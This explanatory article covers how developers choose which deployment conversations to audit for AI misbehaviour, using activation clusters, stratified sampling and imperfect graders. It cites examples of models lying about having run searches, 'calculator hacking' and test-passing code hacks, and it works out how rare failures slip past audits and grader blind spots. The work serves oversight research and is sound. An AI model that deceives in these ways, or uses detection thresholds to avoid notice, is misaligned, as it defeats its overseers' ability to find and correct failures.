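# Using clusters of a model's internal activations to decide which deployment conversations to audit for safety

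## The proposal and the terms it needs

An audit of a deployed AI model is a close check of its past conversations with users for unsafe or unintended behavior. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), an account of how Anthropic studies the use of its assistant Claude, reports millions of messages a day, far more than a human team could analyze. Using another AI model to read the conversations helps, but careful grading still takes computing power, and people still have to review the grader's work.

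Suppose a developer has two million conversations from last month and can closely check only 3,000 of them. One proposal for choosing the 3,000 is to group the conversations by what happened inside the model while it handled them, then check some groups more heavily than others. The hope is that the model computes differently in different groups, and so might fail differently too.

### What an audit measures

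The *prevalence* of a failure is the share of all traffic in which it occurs. If a model lies about having run a web search in 200 of the two million conversations, the prevalence of that lie is one in ten thousand. Prevalence depends on the unit of traffic. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at the image-sharing company Pinterest count views in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), so a forbidden image seen by a thousand people counts a thousand times as much as one seen by a single person. For a chat model, the unit could be a conversation, a single reply or a whole agent run, in which the model works through a long task with tools. The developer has to choose the unit before counting, because a run of 300 steps has more chances to go wrong than a one-line answer.

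A *grader* is the person or model that decides whether a conversation shows the failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI use a language model as the grader in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They give it one written instruction for each type of misbehavior and finalize the instructions before they measure anything.

When failures are rare, a grader's false flags can far outnumber the failures it misses. Let θ be the true prevalence, r the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. The measured prevalence is then rθ + f(1 − θ). If θ = 0.1%, r = 90% and f = 0.1%, then in a million conversations the grader flags 900 of the 1,000 real failures and 999 harmless conversations. More than half of its flags are false, and the measured prevalence is nearly double the true one. Dobi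 and colleagues therefore tune their grader mainly to keep f low. A developer who knows r and f can also correct the measured prevalence by subtracting f and dividing by r − f. A better method of choosing which conversations to check does not remove the grader's errors.

### Activations, clusters and strata

A language model turns text into numbers, computes with them, and turns the result back into text. The intermediate numbers are its *activations*, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as long lists of numbers. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer produces one list for every token (a word or a piece of a word). A 32-layer model that reads a 1,000-token conversation thus produces about 32,000 lists, each typically thousands of numbers long. Each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and inputs that the model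 handles in similar ways should be near one another in that space.

*Clustering* sorts points into groups by nearness, without using labels. In k-means, the standard method, the user picks the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centers among the points, assigns each point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its assigned points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimize the sum of squared distances between points and their centers. The algorithm does not always find the minimum, and different starting centers can produce different groups. It also returns k groups even when the data have no natural groupings.

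Survey statisticians divide a population into non-overlapping groups, each called a *stratum*, before sampling from it. A pollster might treat regions as strata and interview a fixed number of people in each. K-means puts every conversation into exactly one cluster, so its clusters can be used directly as strata. However, dividing conversations this way makes an estimate more precise only if the failure is much more common in some clusters than in others.

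### The pipeline

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *AcTracer*, built a system of this kind for the related problem of estimating a model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) while labeling only some of the answers. Their design can be applied to user traffic as follows.

1. Record the activations for each conversation at one layer and one token position. Huang and colleagues take a middle layer, such as layer 16 of 32, at the moment before the model produces its first token of output.
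2. Compress each list. They use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points spread out most and keeps only the coordinates along those directions.
3. Cluster the compressed points. They use a variant of k-means that gives every cluster the same number of points, and they set k near the value beyond which extra clusters no longer shrink the distances by much.
4. Treat each cluster as a stratum and audit a small pilot sample from it. They start with two items per cluster, because a single label gives no idea of how much outcomes vary.
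5. Spend the remaining budget where the labels so far suggest it will reduce the error most, which in general means large clusters with mixed outcomes.
6. Reweight. Multiply the failure rate in each cluster by that cluster's share of all traffic, and add up the products.

The last step lets a developer audit clusters at different rates and still estimate the failure rate across all traffic. Suppose one cluster holds 90% of traffic and another holds 10%. The developer audits 1,000 conversations from each and finds one failure in the large cluster and 50 in the small one. The raw failure rate is 51 in 2,000, or about 2.6%. Weighting each cluster's rate by its share of traffic gives an estimated prevalence of 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. Pinterest's system applies the same principle using risk scores instead of clusters. It samples high-scoring items more often, then counts each one for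 less. Dobi and colleagues also give every item a small minimum sampling weight so that it has some chance of selection. A developer using clusters would likewise need to audit something from every cluster, because reweighting cannot estimate the failure rate in a cluster with no audited conversations.

Storing one list of 4,096 two-byte numbers per conversation takes about 16 gigabytes for two million conversations. Keeping every layer and every token would multiply that by tens of thousands, so auditors have to choose which layer and token to record. A choice that works on a benchmark may not work on deployment conversations. For example, activations from just before the first output token reflect the model's reaction to the request. If an agent goes wrong at its 180th tool call because of something it encountered at the 179th, those early activations may hold no trace of it.

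AcTracer also picks items within each cluster so that the model's confidence scores in the sample match those in the whole cluster, rather than drawing items at random. This may help on a benchmark, but the usual margins of error for stratified samples assume random draws, so a developer who plans to publish a prevalence estimate with a margin of error has good reason to draw at random.

### Estimating a failure and finding one

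A developer may want to know how common a failure is when it already has a name and a grader, or to discover a failure that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues separate these goals. They first search the conversations for new kinds of misbehavior, then add what they find to their list and choose a fixed grader for each kind. They count how often each kind occurs only after that.

The two aims call for different ways of choosing what to audit. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, worked out the mathematics of a closely related problem. In what they call active surveying, the goal is to learn what proportion of a collection belongs to some class, and a set of labels is more valuable the less uncertainty it leaves about that proportion. In active search, the goal is to find as many members of the class as possible, and the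 value of a set of labels is the number found. With one label left, the searcher should pick the item most likely to belong to the class, while the surveyor should pick the item whose label will, on average, most reduce the remaining uncertainty, which may well be a different item.

Their smallest example shows why groups matter to a searcher. Two items are known to share the same label, and each has a 20% chance of being a hit. A third, unrelated item has a 25% chance. A searcher who can label only two items and starts with the likeliest one, the third, expects 0.45 hits overall. One who starts with a linked item expects 0.6, because after a hit the partner is a certain hit, and after a miss the searcher can still try the third. If failures cluster in activation space, an auditor who confirms one failure can look for others near it.

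Active search still requires someone who can label each item as a hit or a miss. A failure that no one has named has no grader yet, so a reader has to notice something odd. Variety matters in a search for such failures, because a tenth example of one oddity is much less useful than the first example of another.

Even if every conversation in a cluster of 200 is a failure, the cluster adds only 0.01 percentage points to the prevalence across the two million conversations. An allocation designed to estimate prevalence will therefore rarely assign it more reviews than it received in the pilot. Someone looking for unknown failures might read 20 of the 200 immediately, because a small, isolated cluster could contain unfamiliar behavior. Research on slice discovery, the automatic search for coherent subgroups on which a model does worse than average, also aims to find unknown failures.

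An auditor who finds one form of deception in the pilot and spends the budget on that cluster may never find other forms. The same risk exists in *active learning*, in which a classifier helps choose the next items to label. It can start from a biased set of examples and never reach whole subgroups of the target class. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) studies this problem for rare classes, where a classifier can score well overall while missing an entire subgroup.

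### The alternatives

The simplest alternative is *uniform sampling*, which gives every conversation the same chance of selection. Williams and colleagues sample this way when they replay past conversations through a model awaiting release. Uniform sampling doesn't require choosing a layer or distance measure, or guessing where failures lie. The failure rate in the sample directly estimates prevalence, and the same sample can be graded later for other failures. But a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, with a correction for the skew it introduces, as a possible way to find such rare failures.

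A developer can also cluster conversations by their text. In Tamkin and colleagues' system, a model extracts a description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. A second program converts the description into a *text embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and k-means then groups the embeddings. A person can read what a text cluster is about, which is rarely true of an activation cluster. Outside researchers can use this method without access to the model's internals, and the clusters keep their meaning when the developer releases a new model, whereas activation clusters need rebuilding each time. But to protect privacy, the system discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and an auditor looking for rare failures might want those clusters.

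Testers can instead write prompts meant to provoke failure. These prompts can cover situations that are rare or absent in past traffic, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) recommends them for rare but severe risks. But the failure rate on prompts chosen to be difficult does not show how often the model fails for ordinary users. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) adds that a deployed model has orders of magnitude more interactions than any evaluation can simulate, so users keep encountering behavior that testing never produced.

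If a developer already has a signal of trouble, such as a classifier's score or a user's complaint, sampling by that signal may find the failures it covers better than any kind of clustering. However, *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (2026), a practitioner's guide, notes that a classifier favors problems it can already detect and that complaints miss problems that users don't report.

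### Why activations, and what could go wrong

The main reason to prefer activations to text is that a model can process two requests differently even when they read alike. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a research note from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains this idea carefully. In one of its examples, a language model writes a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may lack the correct answer, or it may have the answer but predict that the character would not know it or would lie. Either case can produce the same text.

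An auditor might encounter two conversations in which users ask for a bug fix that makes the tests pass. In one the model repairs the fault, and in the other it writes code that works only for those tests. A text embedding may well place the two conversations close together. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) explores a milder version of this idea, that text groups math problems by subject while activations might group them by solution method.

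Distance between activations, however, is a rough proxy for a difference in processing. ARC wants an explanation of why a behavior normally arises and a test of whether that explanation covers a new case. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* describes a check that slightly changes the model's parameters and flags inputs whose results don't change along with those of trusted inputs. Similar activations at one layer are weaker evidence of similar processing than either of these methods would provide.

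The main worry about the proposal is that a rare failure may not get its own cluster. K-means reduces the total squared distance between conversations and their cluster centers, so large groups count for more. Suppose 100 failing conversations lie well apart from the rest, and giving them their own center would reduce the squared distance by 4 units each, or 400 in total. Splitting an ordinary cluster of 10,000 conversations might reduce it by only 0.1 units each, but that adds up to 1,000, so splitting the large cluster lowers the total more. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) calls this tendency toward clusters of similar size the "uniform effect".

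AcTracer's balanced clustering requires all clusters to be the same size, because very uneven clusters can spoil an estimate. With two million conversations and 500 clusters, each cluster must hold 4,000 conversations, so a distinctive group of 200 has to share a cluster with 3,800 others.

FAISS, a library for searching and clustering large sets of vectors, can add to the problem. It has a fast version of k-means that regularly removes any cluster whose running count falls below a tenth of the average and uses its center to split a large cluster. Weiss (2026) points out in *Small Is Not Dead* that a rule based on size alone cannot distinguish a redundant cluster from one that covers a rare and isolated group. Weiss proposes sparing small clusters whose centers lie far from all the others.

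That repair helps only if the failing conversations lie apart from the others in activation space. A classifier trained on labeled examples can detect a distinction in the activations even when that distinction has little effect on which points are close together. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examines this possibility for categories of moral judgment. Clusters reflect whatever varies most across the traffic, which could be language, subject or length, and the compression in step 2 may already have removed the direction that distinguishes the failing conversations.

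If a cluster contains 200 failures and 3,800 harmless conversations, two pilot draws will both come up clean about 90% of the time, and the cluster will look uniform and safe. Huang and colleagues guard against this by adding a margin to each cluster's apparent variation. The margin shrinks only as labels accumulate, so two clean draws are not enough to treat the cluster as uniform. If the failures are instead scattered thinly over many clusters, a developer who gives each cluster checks in proportion to its size will catch them about as often as with uniform sampling, and less often if they use the pilot results to move checks away from the clusters that contain failures.

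## When dividing traffic into strata sharpens an estimate

Clusters unrelated to failure can still give an unbiased estimate of prevalence, but if the developer divides the audits among them badly, the estimate is less precise than one from uniform sampling. For rare failures, nearly all of the possible gain in precision comes from auditing some clusters at a higher rate than others.

### The stratified estimate

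Let Wₕ be stratum h's share of all traffic, and p̂ₕ the failure rate among the nₕ conversations audited there. The stratified estimate of prevalence is the sum of Wₕp̂ₕ over all strata, which is the reweighting step of the pipeline. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* gives the same number. It counts each audited failure as 1 divided by its probability of selection, adds up the results, and divides by the total number of conversations. If a developer audits 100 of the 20,000 conversations in a cluster, each had a 1 in 200 chance of selection, so each failure found there counts as 200. The estimator also works for designs like Pinterest's, in which every item has its own selection probability.

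An estimate is *unbiased* if its average over all the samples that the design could have drawn equals the true value. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove that the stratified estimate is unbiased for any stratification and any allocation with at least one draw per stratum. In a random sample from one stratum, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the sample's failure rate equals the stratum's true rate on average. Weighting the sample rates by the strata's shares of traffic and adding them therefore gives the overall prevalence on average. Even stratifying by the last digit of each conversation's ID number would give an unbiased estimate.

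The developer has to fix the strata before seeing the labels. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) allows strata that depend on anything observable, including a machine's guess at each label, but not on the true labels. Activation clusters meet this condition because k-means does not use labels. An auditor who redraws the clusters around the failures violates it. Suppose 10,000 uniform audits of two million conversations find four failures, for an estimated prevalence of 0.04%. The auditor then draws a tight boundary around those four, enclosing 100 conversations, of which the other 96 are unaudited. The new stratum has a measured failure rate of 100% but holds only 0.005% of traffic, and no audited failures remain outside it. The estimate for the same traffic drops to 0.005%, an eighth of what it was.

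### Three ways to split the budget

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one audit. Its *variance* is the average squared distance from the truth, and its *standard error* is the square root of the variance. For the stratified estimate, the variance is the sum of Wₕ²sₕ²/nₕ over all strata, where sₕ, the spread, is the standard deviation of the outcome within stratum h. If the outcome is yes-or-no and the failure rate is pₕ, then sₕ² is pₕ(1 − pₕ). The exact formula also multiplies each term by the fraction of the stratum left unaudited, which matters only when auditors check a large part of a stratum.

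With n audits in total and a prevalence of θ, the variances are:

- uniform sampling: θ(1 − θ)/n
- proportional allocation, where nₕ = nWₕ: (sum of Wₕsₕ²)/n
- Neyman allocation, where nₕ is proportional to Wₕsₕ: (sum of Wₕsₕ)²/n

Neyman allocation gives the lowest variance for a given set of strata. One more audit in a stratum that already has nₕ lowers the variance by Wₕ²sₕ²/(nₕ(nₕ + 1)). *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that assigning audits one at a time, each to the stratum where it lowers the variance most, produces the best whole-number allocation for any total number of audits.

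In an example with three strata and 10,000 audits, the overall prevalence is 38 failures per 100,000 conversations. Stratum C holds 1% of traffic but accounts for 20 of those 38 failures.

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Spread | Audits, proportional | Audits, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% | 0.010 | 9,000 | 6,795 |
| B | 9% | 0.1% | 0.032 | 900 | 2,148 |
| C | 1% | 2% | 0.140 | 100 | 1,057 |

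The next table compares the results, with an equal split of 3,333 audits per stratum added.

| Design | Standard error, per 100,000 | Variance against uniform | Failures expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 19.5 | | 3.8 |
| Proportional | 19.4 | −1% | 3.8 |
| Equal | 16.5 | −28% | 70 |
| Neyman | 13.2 | −54% | 24 |

Proportional allocation barely helps because it removes only the random variation in how many conversations come from each stratum. Under uniform sampling, C might supply 90 audits or 110, and proportional allocation fixes the number at 100. But the number of failures among those 100 still varies, often between zero and four, and that variation causes most of the error. The percentage cut in variance from proportional allocation can never exceed the highest failure rate in any stratum, which is 2% here. To halve the variance this way, a developer would need a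 cluster in which at least half of the conversations were failures.

The same method does far better when outcomes are common and the strata separate them well. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 19 question-answering systems for which people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. They sorted each system's 1,000 answers into ten strata by an automatic score. For one system, sampling without these strata had nearly three times the mean squared error of sampling from each stratum in proportion to its size. The gain disappeared in other datasets when they shuffled the scores so that the strata no longer tracked human judgments. Results like these are a poor basis for predicting how much clusters would help with a failure that occurs 38 times in 100,000.

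Neyman allocation improves the estimate when strata have different standard deviations, and those differences remain large even when every failure rate is low. For a rare failure, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the failure rate. Conversations in C fail 200 times as often as those in A, so C's standard deviation is 14 times as large, and a conversation in C is 14 times as likely to be audited. Compared with proportional allocation, this cuts C's contribution to the variance by about 90% and raises A's by about a third. Uniform sampling would need roughly 21,700 audits to reach the same variance.

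The equal split finds almost three times as many failures as Neyman allocation but gives a less precise estimate. With a more extreme split of 8,000 conversations from C and 1,000 each from A and B, an auditor can expect to find about 161 failures, but the variance is more than double that of uniform sampling. With so few audits in A, a single failure there would add 90 per 100,000 to the estimate.

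Unequal allocation can also make the estimate less precise if the clusters are uninformative. If all three strata had the same failure rate, the Neyman split in the table would raise the variance by 23% over uniform sampling. Proportional allocation carries almost no such risk, which is the reason to use it when the developer knows little about the clusters.

### When the spread is unknown

Neyman allocation requires the spread in each stratum, which depends on the failure rates that the audit is supposed to measure. A pilot can estimate these rates, but a small one can miss the failures. Suppose the developer spends 1,000 of the 10,000 audits on a pilot and divides them proportionally, so that A gets 900, B gets 90 and C gets 10. About 68% of the time, the pilot finds no failures, so every estimated spread is zero and Neyman's formula divides zero by zero. In another 6% of cases, the pilot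 finds failures only in A, so the formula assigns all 9,000 remaining audits to A and none to C, which contains more than half of the failures.

Smoothing prevents this. One simple version adds half a failure and half a success to each stratum's count before computing the spread. After a pilot with no failures, C's estimated failure rate is then 0.5/11, or 4.5%, while A's is 0.5/901, or 0.06%. C's smaller pilot leaves more uncertainty, so its smoothed spread is larger. Neyman's formula now divides the other 9,000 audits into about 6,370 for A, 2,000 for B and 630 for C. That is close to the ideal split, but partly by luck. When the pilot finds no failures, the formula assigns audits roughly in proportion to the square root of each stratum's size, which suits this example because the smaller strata have higher failure rates. If all strata failed equally often, the same split would raise the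 variance by about 15%.

The right amount of smoothing depends on how common the failure is. Liu, Liu and colleagues add a constant to each stratum's estimated spread so that no stratum gets too few samples. They use 0.75 for benchmark questions, which models get wrong fairly often. In the three-stratum example, the true spreads run from 0.01 to 0.14, so adding 0.75 would make them almost equal and return the allocation to nearly proportional to stratum size.

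A developer can also set a floor, a minimum number of audits for every stratum. Morikawa and colleagues recommend one to protect small groups that matter for safety. Even a floor of 500 has no downside in this example with three strata, but with 500 clusters and 3,000 audits, a floor of two uses a third of the audits.

A single pilot also wastes information, because the labels collected after it aren't used to improve the estimated spreads. *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples* (Carpentier and Munos, 2012) analyzes a rule that updates these estimates after every draw. The rule starts with two draws per stratum. Before each later draw, it multiplies Wₕ/nₕ by an upper bound on each stratum's spread, which is the estimated spread plus an allowance of A/√nₕ, and samples from the stratum with the highest result. The allowance serves the same purpose as the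 margin in AcTracer.

They prove that, for K strata of equal size, the variance exceeds that of perfect Neyman allocation by at most order K^(1/3)/n^(4/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no rule can improve on this order in the worst case. Since the variance under Neyman allocation falls as 1/n, the relative penalty falls only as the cube root of K/n, and halving it takes eight times as many audits per stratum. The worst case in their proof closely resembles a safety audit, because half of the strata have yes-or-no outcomes that are mostly "no", with rates too similar to distinguish within the audit budget.

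The number of useful clusters is limited. Splitting strata more finely lowers the variance that perfect allocation could reach, but it leaves fewer draws for estimating the spread within each stratum. When Carpentier and Munos tried their rule on the pricing of a financial option, the error first fell and then rose as they added strata.

The allowance is too large when failures are rare. With three strata and 10,000 audits, their theory sets A above 6. After 1,000 draws from a stratum, the allowance is still about 0.2, which is more than the true spread of even stratum C. The sizes of the strata would then affect the allocation more than the audit's findings about failures. A developer could choose a smaller A by judgment, but would lose the guarantee.

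TS-Neyman, which Morikawa and colleagues introduced in June 2026, uses randomness in place of an allowance. It keeps a probability distribution over each stratum's variance, starting from a prior and updating with every label. At each step it draws one variance per stratum from these distributions, computes how much one more audit in each stratum would lower the estimate's variance if the draws were correct, and audits a conversation from the stratum with the largest drop. A stratum with few labels has a wide distribution, so its drawn variance is sometimes high and it gets another audit.

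Morikawa and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of strata that each have some variation in outcomes, the share of audits given to each stratum converges to Neyman's allocation as the budget grows. In the limit, the estimate has the same variance as if the developer had known the spread of outcomes in each stratum from the start. The proofs assume that each label arrives before the auditor chooses the next item, which suits an automatic grader better than a team of reviewers working through batches.

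In simulations with five strata, model error rates from 2% to 35%, and budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels, the method's mean squared error stayed within about 15% of that under perfect Neyman allocation. Splitting the labels equally across strata was 36% to 49% worse than perfect allocation. A rule that relied on its pilot estimates was 4 to 38 times worse, and a greedy rule that always followed its current estimates was up to 79 times worse.

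The next experiment used real online comments from the CivilComments dataset, divided into five equal groups by a classifier's confidence. The classifier mislabeled 31% of comments in the least confident group and 2% in the most confident. With 2,000 labels, perfect allocation would give the least confident group 703, while TS-Neyman gave it 695 on average and the greedy rule gave it 1,506. Yet at most budgets, TS-Neyman's mean squared error was only about 7% to 14% lower than that of an equal split.

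The lowest error rate in these tests is 200 times stratum A's. At very low rates the prior matters much more, because it acts like a few imaginary failures added to each stratum. The number added is the product of the prior's two settings, its strength and its starting guess at the variance. If that product is 2, a developer with 500 clusters starts with 1,000 imaginary failures, and an audit that finds ten real ones will hardly change the allocation. A weaker prior gives real failures more weight but again risks abandoning a stratum because its first few samples contained no failures.

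Adaptive allocation can also bias the estimate. For example, an auditor might start with a pilot of ten audits in a stratum with a 2% failure rate. If the pilot finds no failures, which happens 82% of the time, the auditor stops and records a rate of zero. Otherwise the auditor checks 1,000 more conversations and averages all the labels. The recorded rate averages about 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate, because pilots that find no failures are left as they are, while pilots that overstate the rate are averaged with 1,000 more labels. The proof of unbiasedness does not cover this procedure, since the number of draws depends on the labels.

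Liu, Zou and colleagues measured milder versions of this effect on the question-answering systems, using 250 labels per system. When pilot results set the later quotas and all labels went into one average, the bias reached 1.83 percentage points, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. An unbiased alternative uses the pilot labels only for the pilot items and estimates the rest of the stratum from the later random draws. When traffic is vast, the pilot labels then contribute almost nothing to the estimate, so if the pilot took a fifth of the budget, the variance rises by about a quarter.

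Removing the bias did not fully fix the intervals. With another unbiased way of combining the labels, they contained the true value 85% to 93% of the time, because the estimated variance was usually too small and occasionally much too large. Audits of rare failures have the same problem even with fixed quotas. Under the Neyman split in the example, stratum A accounts for 68% of the variance, but about half of audits find no failure there, and the usual formula then estimates A's contribution to the variance as zero.

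### Graders that make mistakes

The calculations so far assume a perfect grader. The grader from the earlier example catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In stratum A, it flags about 11 conversations per 10,000, of which only one is a real failure. With this grader, the measured failure rates in A and C differ by a factor of 17 instead of 200.

This removes most of the benefit of stratifying. Neyman allocation recomputed for the grader's labels gives 8,490 audits to A and only 390 to C, and it cuts the variance by 9% instead of 54%. The original Neyman split does slightly worse than uniform sampling. Correcting the estimate for the grader's known error rates removes the bias but not the noise from false flags. The standard error is still at least about 39 per 100,000, which is larger than the prevalence.

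A person can fix most of this problem by rereading every flagged conversation and removing the false flags. Under the original Neyman split, this takes little time because the grader flags only about 32 of the 10,000 conversations, of which about 22 are real failures. The estimate after this review is about 10% too low, because the grader still misses one failure in ten. A single correction for misses would be wrong if the grader does worse in some clusters than in others, so the developer also needs expert labels on conversations that the grader marked harmless.

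### A few expert labels and many cheap ones

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a grader's labels on a large set of conversations with experts' labels on a small random sample. The estimate is the grader's average over the large set, plus the average difference between expert and grader on the sample. Adding this difference cancels the grader's bias. A grader that was always too high by the same amount would not make the estimate less precise, because every expert label would reveal the same difference. Errors that vary from one conversation to the next do add noise.

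The grader's labels can also be multiplied by a weight, λ, in both parts of the estimate. If λ is zero, the estimate uses only the expert labels. The best λ is the slope from a regression of expert labels on grader labels. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies the method separately in each stratum, with its own λ, and weights the results by each stratum's share of traffic. Neyman's rule still applies, but it now uses the spread of the expert label minus λ times the grader's label. Experts should therefore concentrate on large strata where the grader errs unpredictably, which may not be the strata with the most failures.

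One test estimated how often a model's summaries stayed true to the source document, using ten strata based on the grader's score. With 300 human ratings, the interval was about as narrow as one from 600 ratings without a grader. In a simulation where the grader's bias differed between two halves of the data, the unstratified method was barely better than using human labels alone, and stratifying restored the gain. When the strata did not differ, stratifying neither helped nor hurt. The guarantees hold for large samples, so they do not apply to an audit that finds only four failures.

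Mozer and colleagues, who mainly study randomized trials in which people must score essays and other texts by hand, derive the exact variance of the stratified estimator. They find that strata help when the machine's average error differs between them, regardless of how similar the outcomes are within each stratum. An activation cluster in which the audited model often fails is useful for directing audits, but it helps to correct the grader only if the grader's average error there differs from its average error elsewhere.

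The best way to use the imperfect grader's labels changes when failures are rare. Suppose the grader described above labels all two million conversations. It flags about 2,680, of which 684 are real failures, and misses another 76. Experts can check 10,000 conversations. One option is to stratify by the grader's verdict, with flagged conversations in one stratum and all others in a second.

| Use of 10,000 expert labels | Standard error, per 100,000 | Variance against experts alone |
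|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample, experts alone | 19.5 | |
| Uniform sample, full correction (λ = 1) | 32.2 | +173% |
| Uniform sample, best λ | 17.1 | −23% |
| Strata by verdict, proportional | 17.1 | −23% |
| Strata by verdict, Neyman | 6.7 | −88% |

Full correction makes the estimate worse because false flags outnumber real failures almost three to one. Choosing the best λ gives the same gain as stratifying by verdict with proportional allocation, since both use the same information. Liu, Zou and colleagues found a similar overlap on real data. After they sorted answers into ten strata by automatic score, the best possible linear correction cut the error by only another 1% to 5%. They recommend proportional sampling within such strata as a starting point, but the outcomes in their data were common. In this example, proportional allocation misses most of the possible gain.

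Unequal allocation based on scores can also go wrong. Using the automatic scorer's confidence to predict each stratum's spread had effects ranging from a 50% cut in error to a 72% rise across the 19 systems. In the worst case, the scorer rated every answer in the top stratum as almost certainly supported, so the rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to five. People disagreed with the scorer on 23% of those answers.

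By the same measure, Neyman allocation over grader verdicts cuts the variance by 88%, against 54% for the three hypothetical clusters. If a developer can afford to run a decent grader over all traffic, activation clusters have to improve on that 88%. They can help more when grading everything costs too much, or when no grader exists yet. The grader-based design is weak at finding the 76 failures that the grader missed, because the 9,133 expert checks that Neyman allocation assigns to unflagged conversations together find, on average, about a third of one such failure.

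## How often an audit misses a rare failure

An audit can accurately estimate how common a known failure is and still have little chance of catching a new one, because the sample has to contain a case of the new failure before anyone can notice it.

### The chance of seeing at least one case

Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of all conversations and an auditor draws n of them uniformly at random. The sample contains no cases of the failure with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is close to 1 − e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of cases in the sample. The auditor has a 63% chance of seeing the failure when np is 1 and a 95% chance when np is 3.

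| Prevalence | 3,000 audits | 10,000 audits | 100,000 audits | 700,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 50% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a developer needs to audit about 300,000 conversations chosen uniformly at random. The results of smaller audits can be combined over time if the model and its users stay much the same. Twelve monthly audits of 10,000 conversations each together have a 70% chance of including at least one case.

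If n draws contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on their prevalence is about 3/n. This *rule of three* comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients. After 10,000 audited conversations with no failures, the bound is 0.03%, or 600 failures among two million conversations. After 3,000, it is 0.1%, or 2,000 failures.

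These bounds assume that the grader recognizes every case. If it catches only a share r of them, the bound becomes 3/(rn). Catching 90% of the cases of a familiar failure raises the bound by only about 11%. But if the grader recognizes only one in five cases of an unfamiliar failure, the bound after 10,000 clean audits is 3,000 cases in the two million conversations.

### OpenAI's threshold for GPT-5.4

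One case may not be enough to reveal a new kind of failure, since a reader can easily dismiss a single odd reply. Williams and colleagues allowed for this in a prediction they registered before looking at traffic from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They assumed their audit would find any new type of misaligned behavior that appeared at least ten times in the sample, then calculated how common a type must be for almost every sample of that size to contain at least ten cases.

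They accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one type above the threshold and assumed that there were at most ten new types. Allowing each type a 0.5% chance of being missed keeps the total within 5%, because the chance of missing at least one type cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. The threshold is then the lowest prevalence at which a type has at most a 0.5% chance of appearing nine times or fewer in the sample. With about 700,000 sampled items, a type at the threshold appears 20 times on average, which is about 2.86 per 100,000, or one in 35,000.

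That threshold is high mainly because the calculation requires ten occurrences. If one were enough, the threshold would be 0.76 per 100,000. The assumed number of types matters much less. Allowing for 100 new types instead of ten would raise the threshold only to 3.4 per 100,000. Below the threshold, the chance of detection falls quickly. A type that occurs once in 100,000 replies would appear seven times in the sample on average, and has only a 17% chance of appearing ten or more times.

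The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new type of failure, as Williams and colleagues had predicted. This result supports their conclusion only if the audit catches every type that appears ten times. Their evidence that it does comes from one behavior, calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Their automated audit found this behavior in a retrospective test on simulated GPT-5.1 traffic. They call this evidence limited because the behavior was relatively common.

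If the audit needed 20 occurrences to notice a type, the threshold would rise to about 4.8 per 100,000. A blind spot, meaning a chance of overlooking a type no matter how often it appears, would be worse. If that chance is 10%, the error for that type is at least 10%, or 20 times its allowance, and a larger sample does not reduce it. Such blind spots are plausible for deception, because Williams and colleagues' graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to judge its intent.

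The threshold also applies to each type of failure separately, so ten types, each just below it, could together affect almost 29 replies in 100,000. On a service that produces a million replies a day, one such type would occur about 28 times.

OpenAI gives a lower figure, one in 200,000 messages, as the rarest behavior its simulations can be expected to measure. That limit applies to measuring a known behavior, which is easier than discovering a new one. A failure at that rate would appear three or four times in 700,000 replies, enough for a rough count if a grader already exists. If the failure were unknown, it would have about a 0.3% chance of appearing at least ten times in those replies.

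### When uneven auditing improves the odds

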